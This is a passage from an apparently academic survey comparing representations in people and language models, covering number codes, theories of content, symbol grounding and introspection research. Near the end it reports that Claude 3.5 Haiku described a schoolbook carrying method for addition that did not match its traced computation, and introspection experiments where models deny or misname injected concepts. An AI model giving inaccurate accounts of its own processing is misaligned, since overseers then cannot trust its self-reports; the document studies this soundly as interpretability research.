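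It is also unclear how much is left to disagree about when the imitation is perfect. Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent when their intermediate states match one to one and occur in the same order. If we treat each T* as a single step, Anderson's two systems meet this definition, even though one uses a grid and the other a list. If T* really consists of translating, rotating and translating back, it passes through extra states and the equivalence fails. The formats then differ in what happens within a step, which answers and total times can't reveal unless we already know how long each operation takes. Anderson readily agreed that, at a useful level of abstraction, the difference hardly mattered.

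A language model and a person may give the same answers to a set of questions while using different representational formats, or give different answers because they apply different processes to the same format. Looking inside the network can help, but more than one explanation may fit its internal workings too.

### Which of two quantities is larger?

When people see two groups of dots too briefly to count them, their accuracy in judging which group has more depends mainly on the ratio between the two numbers. They find 10 and 11 dots about as hard to tell apart as 100 and 110, but 10 and 15 are much easier. Psychologists have proposed two rival codes for number that would explain this, and both are simple enough to compare exactly.

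In the first, the brain represents a quantity n by its logarithm, ln n, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, which is the same for every quantity. Equal ratios are equally far apart on this scale. If r is the ratio of the larger quantity to the smaller, the distance is ln r. Each of the two quantities has its own noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. The probability of choosing correctly is

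Φ(ln r / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

In the second, the brain represents n on an ordinary linear scale, but the noise grows in proportion to n, with a standard deviation of wn. The distance between the quantities is (r − 1)n, where n is the smaller one, and the standard deviation of the difference is wn√(1 + r²). The n cancels, which leaves

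Φ((r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²))).

With σ and w both set to 0.15, the predictions are as follows.

| Ratio | Example | Correct with logarithmic code | Correct with linear code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 and 11 dots | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| 1.2 | 10 and 12 dots | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| 1.5 | 10 and 15 dots | 97.2% | 96.8% |

The largest gap in the table is about 0.4 percentage points. An experimenter would need more than 6,000 trials at a ratio of 1.5 for that gap to reach two standard errors, even if σ and w were known in advance. In practice, researchers have to estimate both parameters from the same data. Reducing w to 0.145 would make the linear code match the logarithmic one at a ratio of 1.5, but the two would then differ by about half a percentage point at 1.1.

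The two codes do not mimic each other perfectly, but Anderson's recipe gives a linear code that matches the logarithmic one exactly. Let f be the exponential function, which turns ln n back into n. Applying it to a noisy logarithm gives a linear code whose noise has a standard deviation of about 15% of the quantity and is slightly lopsided, with larger errors upwards than downwards. The exponential function never changes which of two values is larger, so this linear code gives the same answer as the logarithmic one on every trial. The small gaps in the table therefore come from an assumption about the shape of the noise, not from the choice between a logarithmic and a linear scale.

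A different task does not necessarily help. Suppose we ask people for the quantity halfway between 10 and 40. The midpoint is 25 on a linear scale and 20 on a logarithmic one. If they choose 20, they could be averaging on a logarithmic scale, or they could have a linear scale and be looking for the number that is the same multiple of 10 as 40 is of it. To conclude that their scale is logarithmic, we would need some independent reason to think that people find a midpoint by averaging.

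### Neurons that respond to number

Recordings from single neurons add another kind of evidence. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to compare numbers of dots. Some neurons responded most to one number, such as three, and less the further the number shown was from it. When plotted on a linear scale, these response curves were lopsided, and they were wider for larger numbers. On a logarithmic or similarly compressed scale, they were more symmetrical and about equally wide.

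This counts against the simplest linear code, with symmetrical noise around each number, and it shows that the cells' responses already lose precision for larger quantities. It is less decisive about the scale itself, because the same firing rates form a symmetrical curve on a logarithmic axis and a lopsided one on a linear axis, and the researcher chooses which axis to use. To show that the brain uses a logarithmic scale, we would also need to know how later processes combine the cells' responses.

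*Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe as part of their epilepsy treatment. Some cells responded selectively to numbers of dots, and largely different cells responded to written numerals. So humans may not have a single code for number to compare with a machine's.

Behaviour also suggests that people treat numerals partly as strings of digits. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, found that people are slower to compare 47 with 62 than 42 with 57, even though both pairs are 15 apart. In the first pair, the smaller number has the larger final digit. A single scale of size, whether linear or logarithmic, does not readily explain this difference.

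### How language models encode numbers

A language model normally receives numbers as text, so numerals are a fairer comparison than dots. Researchers have found several kinds of structure in how models encode numerals. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that larger numbers lie closer together, roughly as on a logarithmic scale, when their activations are reduced to a few dimensions. The paper presents this as a parallel to human perception.

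Other studies found structures with no obvious counterpart in the human work on dots. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, could read each digit of a number separately from a model's activations, with the digits 0 to 9 arranged in a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models with roughly six to eight billion weights, far smaller than today's leading systems. They found that the numbers from 0 to 99 lie approximately on a helix that combines a straight line with several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so 3 and 13 occupy the same point on it and are distinguished by the line and the other circles.

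Such a code makes addition easy. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 3 is at 108 degrees and 4 is at 144. Adding the angles gives 252 degrees, the position of 7. The angles for 8 and 5 add up to 468 degrees, which is one full turn plus 108 degrees. That is the position of 3, the last digit of 13. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the activations directly and found that the helix affected the models' answers, so the models use this structure.

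In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The ratings depended partly on the numbers' distance on a logarithmic scale and partly on how many digits would have to change to turn one into the other. For example, 199 and 200 are very close on a logarithmic scale, but all three of their digits differ.

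People and these models thus share some content, because both have states that carry information about a number's size and, for numerals, its digits. Their geometry partly matches, since both show compression for larger numbers. But reducing activations to a few dimensions can reveal a compressed line even when the distances between the full activation vectors follow another pattern. The circles also bring numbers such as 3 and 13 together, unlike the curves for dots. Nobody has shown that the formats match. The helix differs from a set of cells that each prefer one number, but people might have something like a helix for numerals, which researchers have studied much less at the level of single cells. As for functional use, the models use the helix to add, while researchers recorded the monkeys' neurons as the monkeys compared dots. Showing that the uses match would require giving both systems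 the same task and testing which internal states affect the answer.

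## Why the content of a representation can be described in more than one way

Anderson argued that we cannot determine the format of a representation from behaviour. Its content, or what it is about, poses a different problem, because several answers may remain even after we know everything that happens inside the animal.

When something small and dark moves past a frog, certain cells in its visual system fire and the frog snaps at it. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet. Whether the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet depends on what the firing of those cells represents. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, discusses three candidates that philosophers have defended: "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing". The frog is mistaken if the content is "fly", but not if it is "small dark moving thing".

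| What the frog snaps at | If the content is "fly" | If it is "frog food" | If it is "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | correct | correct | correct |
| An edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A fly that frogs can't digest | correct | mistaken | correct |
| A pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

If the four objects look alike to the frog, its cells fire and its tongue moves in the same way each time. Recording from more cells would not help us choose between the three candidates, because all three are compatible with the same activity in the frog and differ only in which snaps would be errors.

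### When a cause counts as a mistake

Robins and De Brigard explain in *Introduction to the Topical Collection 'Locating Representations in the Brain'* why it is too simple to say that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a hiker sees a twig and takes it for a snake. If the hiker's state represents whatever causes it, and twigs sometimes cause it, then it represents "snake or twig", and the hiker was right. On this view, the cause of every apparent error becomes part of what the state represents, so the state is never wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

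We cannot identify what the frog's cells represent by finding what their firing makes most probable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a fly is nearby when the cells fire. The chance that a fly *or an eagle* is nearby must be at least 90%, because adding an alternative can never make a claim less probable. By this test, "fly or eagle" would be at least as good an answer as "fly".

Some properties also always occur together. Robins and De Brigard use Quine's example of animals with hearts, all of which have kidneys. Anything that causes someone to think "that has a heart" also has kidneys, but thinking about hearts is not the same as thinking about kidneys.

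The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to separate errors from correct uses of a representation by asking which of its causes depend on others. Someone who has learned to recognise copperheads, a venomous snake, may mistake a harmless water snake for one. Water snakes cause the thought "copperhead" only because copperheads do, but copperheads would still cause it if water snakes didn't. Fodor therefore counts the thought as an error when a water snake causes it.

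Fodor's test doesn't seem to count a frog's snap at a pellet as an error. If all flies turned white, frogs would ignore them and still snap at dark pellets, so the response to pellets does not depend on the response to flies. The test therefore supports describing the content as "small dark moving thing". It is also hard to apply to thoughts about unicorns, because unicorns have never caused anything, and critics doubt that anyone can say which causal link is the basic one without already assuming which uses are correct.

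### What the detector is for

*Teleological* theories explain content by biological function instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and it misrepresents when something else sets it off. Snapping at pellets never helped frogs survive, so the content no longer has to include pellets just because they cause the firing.

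Three candidates remain because flies, food and small dark moving things were mostly the same objects in the ponds where frogs evolved, so selection that favoured catching one favoured catching them all. In Egan's examples, Kim Sterelny chose "fly", Ruth Millikan "frog food" and Karen Neander "small dark moving thing". Millikan chose food because she looks at how the rest of the animal uses the signal, and a frog's stomach needs food. Neander goes by what the cells respond to. She argues that the relevant cells in toads represent a moving wormlike stimulus, because they respond to anything that looks like one, edible or not, and don't respond to food that looks different.

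Nicholas Shea tries to narrow the answer further in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which Egan reviews. He first identifies a "task function", an outcome that a system produces from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has reinforced. For the frog, the outcome is getting food. Engineers can also design a task function into a machine. Shea then asks which relation between internal states and the world the system exploits to achieve the outcome. The relation may be a correlation, as in the frog, or a structural correspondence, as when place cells that fire together represent places that are close together.

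When a representation correlates with several things, Shea chooses the correlation that explains the animal's success without help from another. The frog's cells fire at small dark moving things, but this explains how frogs got fed only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. The cells also fire at nutritious flying objects, which explains the feeding without that addition. Shea concludes that the firing represents a nutritious flying object, so firing at the pellet is an error.

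Egan objects that these correlations are equally objective and that the frog exploits them all equally. In her view, the last explanation looks more direct only because Shea has already described the task as getting nutrients. She argues that a theorist's preference for simple explanations can't determine what a frog's cells represent.

Shea insists that explanatory relations are facts about the world, and he is partly right. The mechanism would not have spread if flies had been dark but useless as food, which helps explain why frogs have it. The cells would not have fired if flies had been nutritious but white, which helps explain when the mechanism operates. Shea needs a reason why only the first fact should determine the content, and it is hard to find one that doesn't depend on which of these two things we want to explain.

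### Gavagai

W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "food" or "let's go hunting" would also fit. The linguist can rule out some translations by checking whether people also say "gavagai" when they are eating fish.

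Other translations are harder to rule out. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, and nobody can point at one without pointing at the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is "the same as" that one, but would first have to translate "the same as". A rival linguist who takes the native phrase to mean "part of the same animal as" will expect the same answers. The rival can keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others.

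Quine thought that if two complete translations fit everything the speakers say and would say, no further fact makes one of them right, so the linguist's problem is not merely a lack of evidence. The same reasoning applies between speakers of the same language, since someone could in principle interpret a neighbour's "rabbit" as referring to attached rabbit parts.

A moving pellet fits the description "small dark moving thing" but not "food", whereas no object fits only one of "rabbit" and "attached rabbit parts". Quine's linguist could use only behaviour, but researchers can also study vision. If they found that human vision picks out whole objects before their parts, that would be a reason to prefer "rabbit", though Quine's followers could ask why a fact about vision should decide what a word means.

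### Is there a fact to find?

Realists think there is a fact about what a state represents, regardless of how people find it useful to describe it. Their best argument is that content explains success and failure. A frog catches flies from many angles, in different light and with different movements. A list that paired each pattern of light on the retina with a tongue movement might predict every snap, but it would omit what the successful snaps have in common, which is that there was food where the frog aimed. Shea argues that explanations like this, which depend on facts outside the animal, are the reason for positing representations.

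If realists are right, a person's state can have a content that neither the person nor any scientist has yet identified. Researchers may have to study the person's past as well as their brain to find this content, because functions depend on history. Realists can also accept that the content is less precise than our words. For example, the frog might have been wrong about the pellet without there being any fact about whether it was looking for flies or food.

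Scientists appear to investigate facts about what a representation represents. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* mentions a debate over whether place cells represent an animal's current location or the direction in which it intends to move. An animal in one place can intend to go left or right, so an experiment can show whether the cells' firing follows location or intended direction.

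The experiment shows only a correlation, and Egan thinks there is no further fact about content to discover. She accepts that the internal structures are real and cause behaviour. But when a neuroscientist says that a cell "represents" an edge, Egan calls this a "gloss", a convenient shorthand for the cell's correlation with edges under normal conditions. The scientist chooses the gloss to suit a purpose. "Moving wormlike stimulus" suits someone who wants to know what a toad's cells respond to, while "food" may suit someone who wants to know how the response benefits the toad. Egan argues that scientists could state everything they know about how toads recognise prey, including why toads sometimes fail, in purely causal terms.

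This explains why the dispute about the frog has gone on so long without anyone proposing an experiment to settle it. For people, it implies that there are many hidden facts about which structures exist, what they correlate with and what they cause, but no further fact about what they really represent. Whether a person and a network represent the same thing would then depend partly on why we are asking.

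Shea replies that Egan has conceded everything he needs, because the combination of correlation, function and use is what he means by representation. Heemskerk, who defends the explanatory role of content, describes Egan's gloss in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* as a way for scientists to market their research. Egan's view is also easier to accept for toads than for people, because somebody has to supply the gloss, and that person's thoughts seem to be about toads before anyone interprets them. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan applies her account to people's thoughts too, including thoughts about Paris and Napoleon, and denies that there is any special relation between a thought about Paris and the city itself.

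Daniel Dennett attributed content on the basis of patterns in behaviour. When we take what he called the *intentional stance* towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. To defend this method, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss something real if they did not see that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market.

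For Dennett, facts about a person's beliefs are facts about patterns in their behaviour, including what they would do in situations that never arise. On his view, much of this pattern may be unknown, but it is not stored somewhere in the brain. If two interpretations predict the whole pattern equally well, neither is the true one. Realists object that a puppet under remote control could show the same pattern without representing anything itself, which suggests that the source of the behaviour matters too.

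### Words or the world?

A language model has internal states that vary with whether a text is about uranium. These states might represent uranium, or only the word "uranium" and the words that usually appear near it. Stevan Harnad posed an older version of this problem in 1990, when he imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols, never to the things they stand for.

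Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models escape this circle. They claim that the models' states have content that does not depend on how human readers interpret the output. They do not claim that the models understand anything or have minds. Their argument rests on a teleological theory that sets two conditions for content. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have favoured the state *because* it carries that information.

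The first condition is easier to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they have heard or read about it. A language model has a similar indirect link to the world, through training text written by people who live in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that, unlike people, a model trained only on text depends on such links for everything.

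To meet the second condition, they rely mainly on the later training on people's preferences between answers. When people prefer the more accurate answer, this training favours internal states that help the model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is. The model doesn't have to succeed every time, just as the frog doesn't have to catch every fly.

They argue more tentatively that word prediction alone is sometimes enough. There are far more descriptions than situations, so predicting text by tracking the situation requires storing less than memorising descriptions. Their example is a small network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of games of Othello, a board game, and developed internal states that track the pieces on the board.

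On this account, senses and bodies matter only if training makes use of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, represents anything in the world, because its training rewarded only good matches. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps, but nobody retrained the model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body gave the model no new content. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training does connect internal states with successful action.

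In this theory, content depends on history. A network whose weights matched a trained model's by pure chance would have no content until it had learned something, though nobody could tell the two networks apart by examining their weights and activations. Likewise, an exact copy of a person that formed by accident would at first represent nothing, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

A process can select for one result by favouring states that track something else. Natural selection favoured human brains because they helped people reproduce, but most human thoughts are not about reproduction. This is an objection to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which argues that any beliefs the models had would be about statistical relations between words, because the models learn to predict words throughout their training.

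*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models learn patterns in how people describe the world rather than patterns in the world itself. Most people also know about uranium only through descriptions. The paper answers that human concepts also rest on sensory experience, action and social norms. A person who has never seen uranium has handled metal and been ill, and can connect these experiences with what they read. Text-only models can't do this, but someone who thinks that content requires such experience still has to show why.

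*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) is a harder challenge because it starts from the same kind of theory as Coelho Mollo and Millière. It concludes that word prediction produces states that represent which words occur together, and that later training makes those states represent human beliefs rather than the world. The people who judge the model's answers prefer those they *believe* to be accurate, so if they share a misconception, training will favour it.

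This is the same problem as with the frog. Truth and the judges' beliefs usually coincide in training, just as food and small dark moving things coincide in a pond, so a history that rewarded tracking one also rewarded tracking the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific theories. But they can't easily dismiss this worry, because the dispute is about which of two contents the models' states have.

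The challenge applies to people too, but not to everything they know. Teachers also reward the answers they believe, so a pupil may learn their mistakes. But a child who wrongly thinks a stove is cold will get burned, whatever the adults believe. Some training corrects a model in a similar way. If developers reward a model for writing programs that run, a faulty program will fail even if a judge thinks it works.

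Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding, but one reader of the 2026 summary rejected the whole approach because a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and said that more causal complexity would change nothing. If the objection is instead that causes and histories can never produce content, it applies equally to neurons, and another reader asked how the chemistry inside our skulls acquires meaning.

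*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's internal states and the structure of the world is not enough to give those states content. But it treats content about the world as a real empirical possibility, even for models trained only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents might be "alien" and fit no human concept. "Uranium" and "the word 'uranium'" could both describe them poorly, just as "fly" and "food" could both describe poorly what the frog represents.

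### Beliefs, goals and agents

Realists usually interpret a system's states one at a time. Dennett's method has to interpret them together, because a pattern of behaviour supports an interpretation only if the beliefs and goals it attributes make sense together. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea argues that realists should also require some coherence before they call a system an agent. For example, someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep their friends' respect. If they weighed these goals differently from one moment to the next, they would keep undermining their own efforts. The more complex a system's goals, the more it needs some mechanism to prevent this.

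Sprevak and Fallon take Shea's argument to mean that if we grant that a system is an agent, we can't attribute just any set of representations to it. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a file, restores it and deletes it again. We could explain each step by attributing a new goal to the assistant, but the more often we did this, the less reason we would have to call it an agent. This constraint helps in interpreting whole systems, but it can't settle what the frog represents, because a frog that wanted flies and a frog that wanted food would both behave coherently. Incoherence also wouldn't show that a system has no representations, since Shea requires coherence only of agents. Shea also describes substantial incoherence as normal in human action, so even agents need not be strictly coherent.

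Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, he argues, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system has a proposition as a goal, believes it or is merely supposing it.

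Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that would record a system's most important attitudes as they occur. The log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined being given every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody has such complete information about a person, but researchers can come close to it for a neural network because they can inspect every weight and activation.

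Chalmers disagrees with critics who say that AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs, because people are often wrong as well, and a consistently wrong answer may express a false belief. He compares a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question to people who have no settled view, a state Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". He responds to the objection that only things with minds can have beliefs by proposing a broader category of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have. This avoids the objection but weakens the claim, because someone who says that a person believes it is cold normally means more than that the person has an attitude a thermostat could have.

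Even with complete knowledge of a network, researchers would need a theory of which internal facts amount to which attitudes before they could produce a thought log. Chalmers accepts that no complete theory exists, but he expects a good one to combine information (what a state correlates with) and use (what it leads the system to do). Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. He says it is "tricky" to determine whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

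The two principles can also give different answers. The frog's cells represent "small dark moving thing" if content depends on information, because that is what makes them fire, but "food" if it depends on use, because the firing leads to eating. Someone writing a thought log for the frog would have to choose between the two descriptions, even with a recording of every neuron.

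## What people and language models report about their own thinking

A frog can't tell us whether it is after flies or food, but people can answer questions about what they are thinking, and language models can produce answers to the same questions. These answers may be about what someone experiences, what caused them to judge or act as they did, or the format in which their brain holds the information. People seem unable to report the format. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought it would be absurd to ask people whether they store the meanings of animal names in a tree-like hierarchy. Someone who has just given their mother's maiden name can't say how they retrieved it.

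### Explaining one's own choices

More surprisingly, Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people know little about why they make ordinary choices. In one study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and later had to name things such as a detergent. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of the brand Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair raised the share of people who gave the expected word from 10% to 20% on average. Although nearly everyone still remembered the pairs, few mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

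In another study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

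Nisbett and Wilson described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them what would affect the results. These observers' predictions closely resembled the participants' reports, including the mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups relied on general beliefs about what causes what. Someone explaining why they enjoyed a party, for example, has probably considered why people enjoy parties, and perhaps checked that no one they strongly disliked was there. Such explanations will often be correct, because common-sense beliefs about causes often are.

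The main criticism is that participants could not have observed what the experimenters wanted them to report. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant saw only one version of an experiment, but the effect appears only when we compare groups. Of every 100 people who memorised a word pair, about 20 gave the expected word, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. Those 10 were right if they said the pair made no difference, but neither they nor the experimenters could tell who they were. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right to name some other cause as more important, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

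This criticism explains why people overlooked an influence, but not why they confidently reported influences that weren't there, or why they did no better than observers, who couldn't introspect on those people's thinking.

Herbert Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson objected to the timing and wording of Nisbett and Wilson's questions. They thought people could report accurately on their thinking while they solved a problem, as long as they only voiced what was already in mind and didn't try to explain it. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence doesn't contradict this, because their participants answered "why" questions seconds or minutes later. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accept that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. For example, someone who multiplies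 17 by 24 in their head can report the intermediate results, but not how they know that 4 times 7 is 28.

### Random beeps and missing images

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to reduce the delay between an experience and the report of it. His participants carry a device that beeps at random moments, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within about a day, an interviewer asks them about these moments and discourages explanations and generalisations. Someone who claims always to think in words may report few words in these samples. Some participants report thoughts without any words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will come by car or by truck.

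A report like this does not show what format the thought had. Something in the person's brain must distinguish the car from the truck, and it has some format whether or not the person is aware of it. Likewise, someone who hears an inner sentence may have composed it from a thought in a different format.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a 2007 book with Hurlburt about one participant's samples, doubts that people can reliably describe even their own experience. Many people believe they see a wide scene in sharp detail until they hold a playing card at the edge of their vision and find that they can't identify it. In the 1950s, most Americans in surveys said they dreamed in black and white, while later generations mostly reported colour. Schwitzgebel suspects that people's descriptions followed the films of their time rather than their dreams. Hurlburt can reply that his interviews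 are designed to avoid such general claims. But nobody has an independent record of what a participant experienced before a beep, so it is hard to show that the interviews work.

People's reports of mental imagery differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Mental Imagery* notes that since Francis Galton's studies in the 1880s, a few people have said they rarely or never experience any. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this *aphantasia* in 2015. People with aphantasia can often say how many windows their home has, and they do well on many tasks that psychologists had assumed require imagery.

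In 2010, Zeman's team described a man who had suddenly lost the ability to visualise. He performed normally on standard tests of imagery and visual memory. He also judged rotated shapes accurately, but his response time did not increase with the angle of rotation, as it usually does. This suggests that he used a different method from most people.

People with aphantasia may have the same representations as everyone else but not experience them as images. Or they may use a different code, such as a list of spatial relations, which by Anderson's argument about mimicry could give the same answers. They might also have ordinary imagery and describe it differently, but there is some evidence against this. After imagining one of two coloured patterns, most people are more likely to see that pattern when the two are shown at once, one to each eye. The psychologists Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson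 found no such effect in a small group of people with aphantasia. So the reports seem to reflect a real difference in how people process images, but we can't tell from them which format either group uses.

The same applies to the walkers in Tübingen, who said they had turned the map into directions. They may have noticed themselves silently rehearsing "right, right, left". If so, their reports are good evidence of how they rehearsed the route, but weaker evidence of how their brains stored it.

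### How Claude explains its arithmetic

When a language model explains how it reached an answer, researchers can compare the explanation with the computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

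Dehaene and colleagues liken this to the fictitious accounts that people give of their own mental processes. We would also expect it from a person under Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since the school method is the most familiar explanation of how anyone adds. But the same explanation could well be true of someone who added the numbers column by column, because those steps are slow enough to notice.

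The trace is an imperfect record of the computation because the Anthropic team studied a simplified substitute for parts of the network. They then changed activations in the original network to check that it responded as expected. Their evidence is still much more direct than what psychologists have about a person doing the same sum.

### Planting a concept

The addition example shows that a model can describe its own processing wrongly, but some of its other reports might still depend on its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by planting concepts in Claude models' activations. Anthropic first published the experiments in 2025.

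For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a layer's activations just before the model responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. This gave a vector v for the word's concept. In the main experiment, he told the model in a prompt that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. Meanwhile, he replaced the layer's normal activation vector a with a + sv, where s is the strength of the injection.

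A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent response, reported detecting an injected thought and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injected concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, the standard Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, that result would occur only about 5% of the time.

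The injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its reports of detecting them. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming detections so that it could talk about the planted concept. When invited to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still reported detections at nearly the same rate, 18%.

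Failures were much more common than successes. In one response after Lindsey planted "ocean", the model denied that there was an injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful responses often included vivid details about how the thought felt, which the experiment couldn't verify. Even a correct report of a planted thought about the number seven would reveal only the thought's content, not whether the model encodes numbers on a helix.

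In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. The model later called the word an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

Petter Johansson and his colleagues ran a similar experiment on people, which Dehaene and colleagues cite as an example of the gap between how we act and how we think we act. Johansson's team asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most failed to notice, and many explained why they had preferred it.

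### Replications in other models

Researchers have repeated the main experiment on models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts, with 100 trials for each, and found that the model detected them 38.2% of the time on average. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It was good at detecting garlic and scorpions but never detected irony, pillows or mirrors. Claude Opus 4.1 had been best at abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a kind of concept that one model detects well may not be one that another does.

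Prompts also affect accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that one of Meta's Llama models was right 75.2% of the time without background information, but only 37.9% of the time after it received a document that encouraged introspection. The document had the opposite effect on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the Qwen model, information about the injection was stronger in the middle layers than near the output, so a model's answers may understate what its activations contain.

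Training can contribute to this. *Latent Introspection* cites a result that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore resemble the shoppers who might have been too embarrassed to admit that position mattered.

### Does the model represent its own state?

Lindsey distinguishes reports that only express a state from reports that depend on the model registering that it is in that state. If an injection makes a model more likely to say "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about itself. Philosophers call a representation of one's own representation a *higher-order representation*. Lindsey asked whether the model *detected* a thought, rather than what it was thinking about, because a correct "yes" seems to require a higher-order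 representation. He acknowledges that this evidence is only indirect.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found reason to doubt that models have much access to the planted concept itself. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama models and, like Lindsey, found no false alarms, although they ran only 30 and 50 control trials. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess. In the same way, a driver may hear that something is wrong with the engine and blame the fan belt only because fan belts often break. Gemma did somewhat better, naming the right concept for 47% to 66% of the injections it detected, depending on how easy the concept was to detect.

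*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions what this shows. A model might represent one of its own states as unusual, or it might simply react to an irregularity in its processing and report it. In tests reported in *Latent Introspection*, models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matched changes to their input text. We would expect a model to distinguish them if it represented its own states as its own.

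Lindsey found some contrary evidence. When he planted an unrelated concept in Claude models as they read a sentence, they could both name the concept and copy the sentence at rates well above chance, so they could keep the two apart in their answers at least some of the time. But this may only require storing the two differently, without representing either as a thought.

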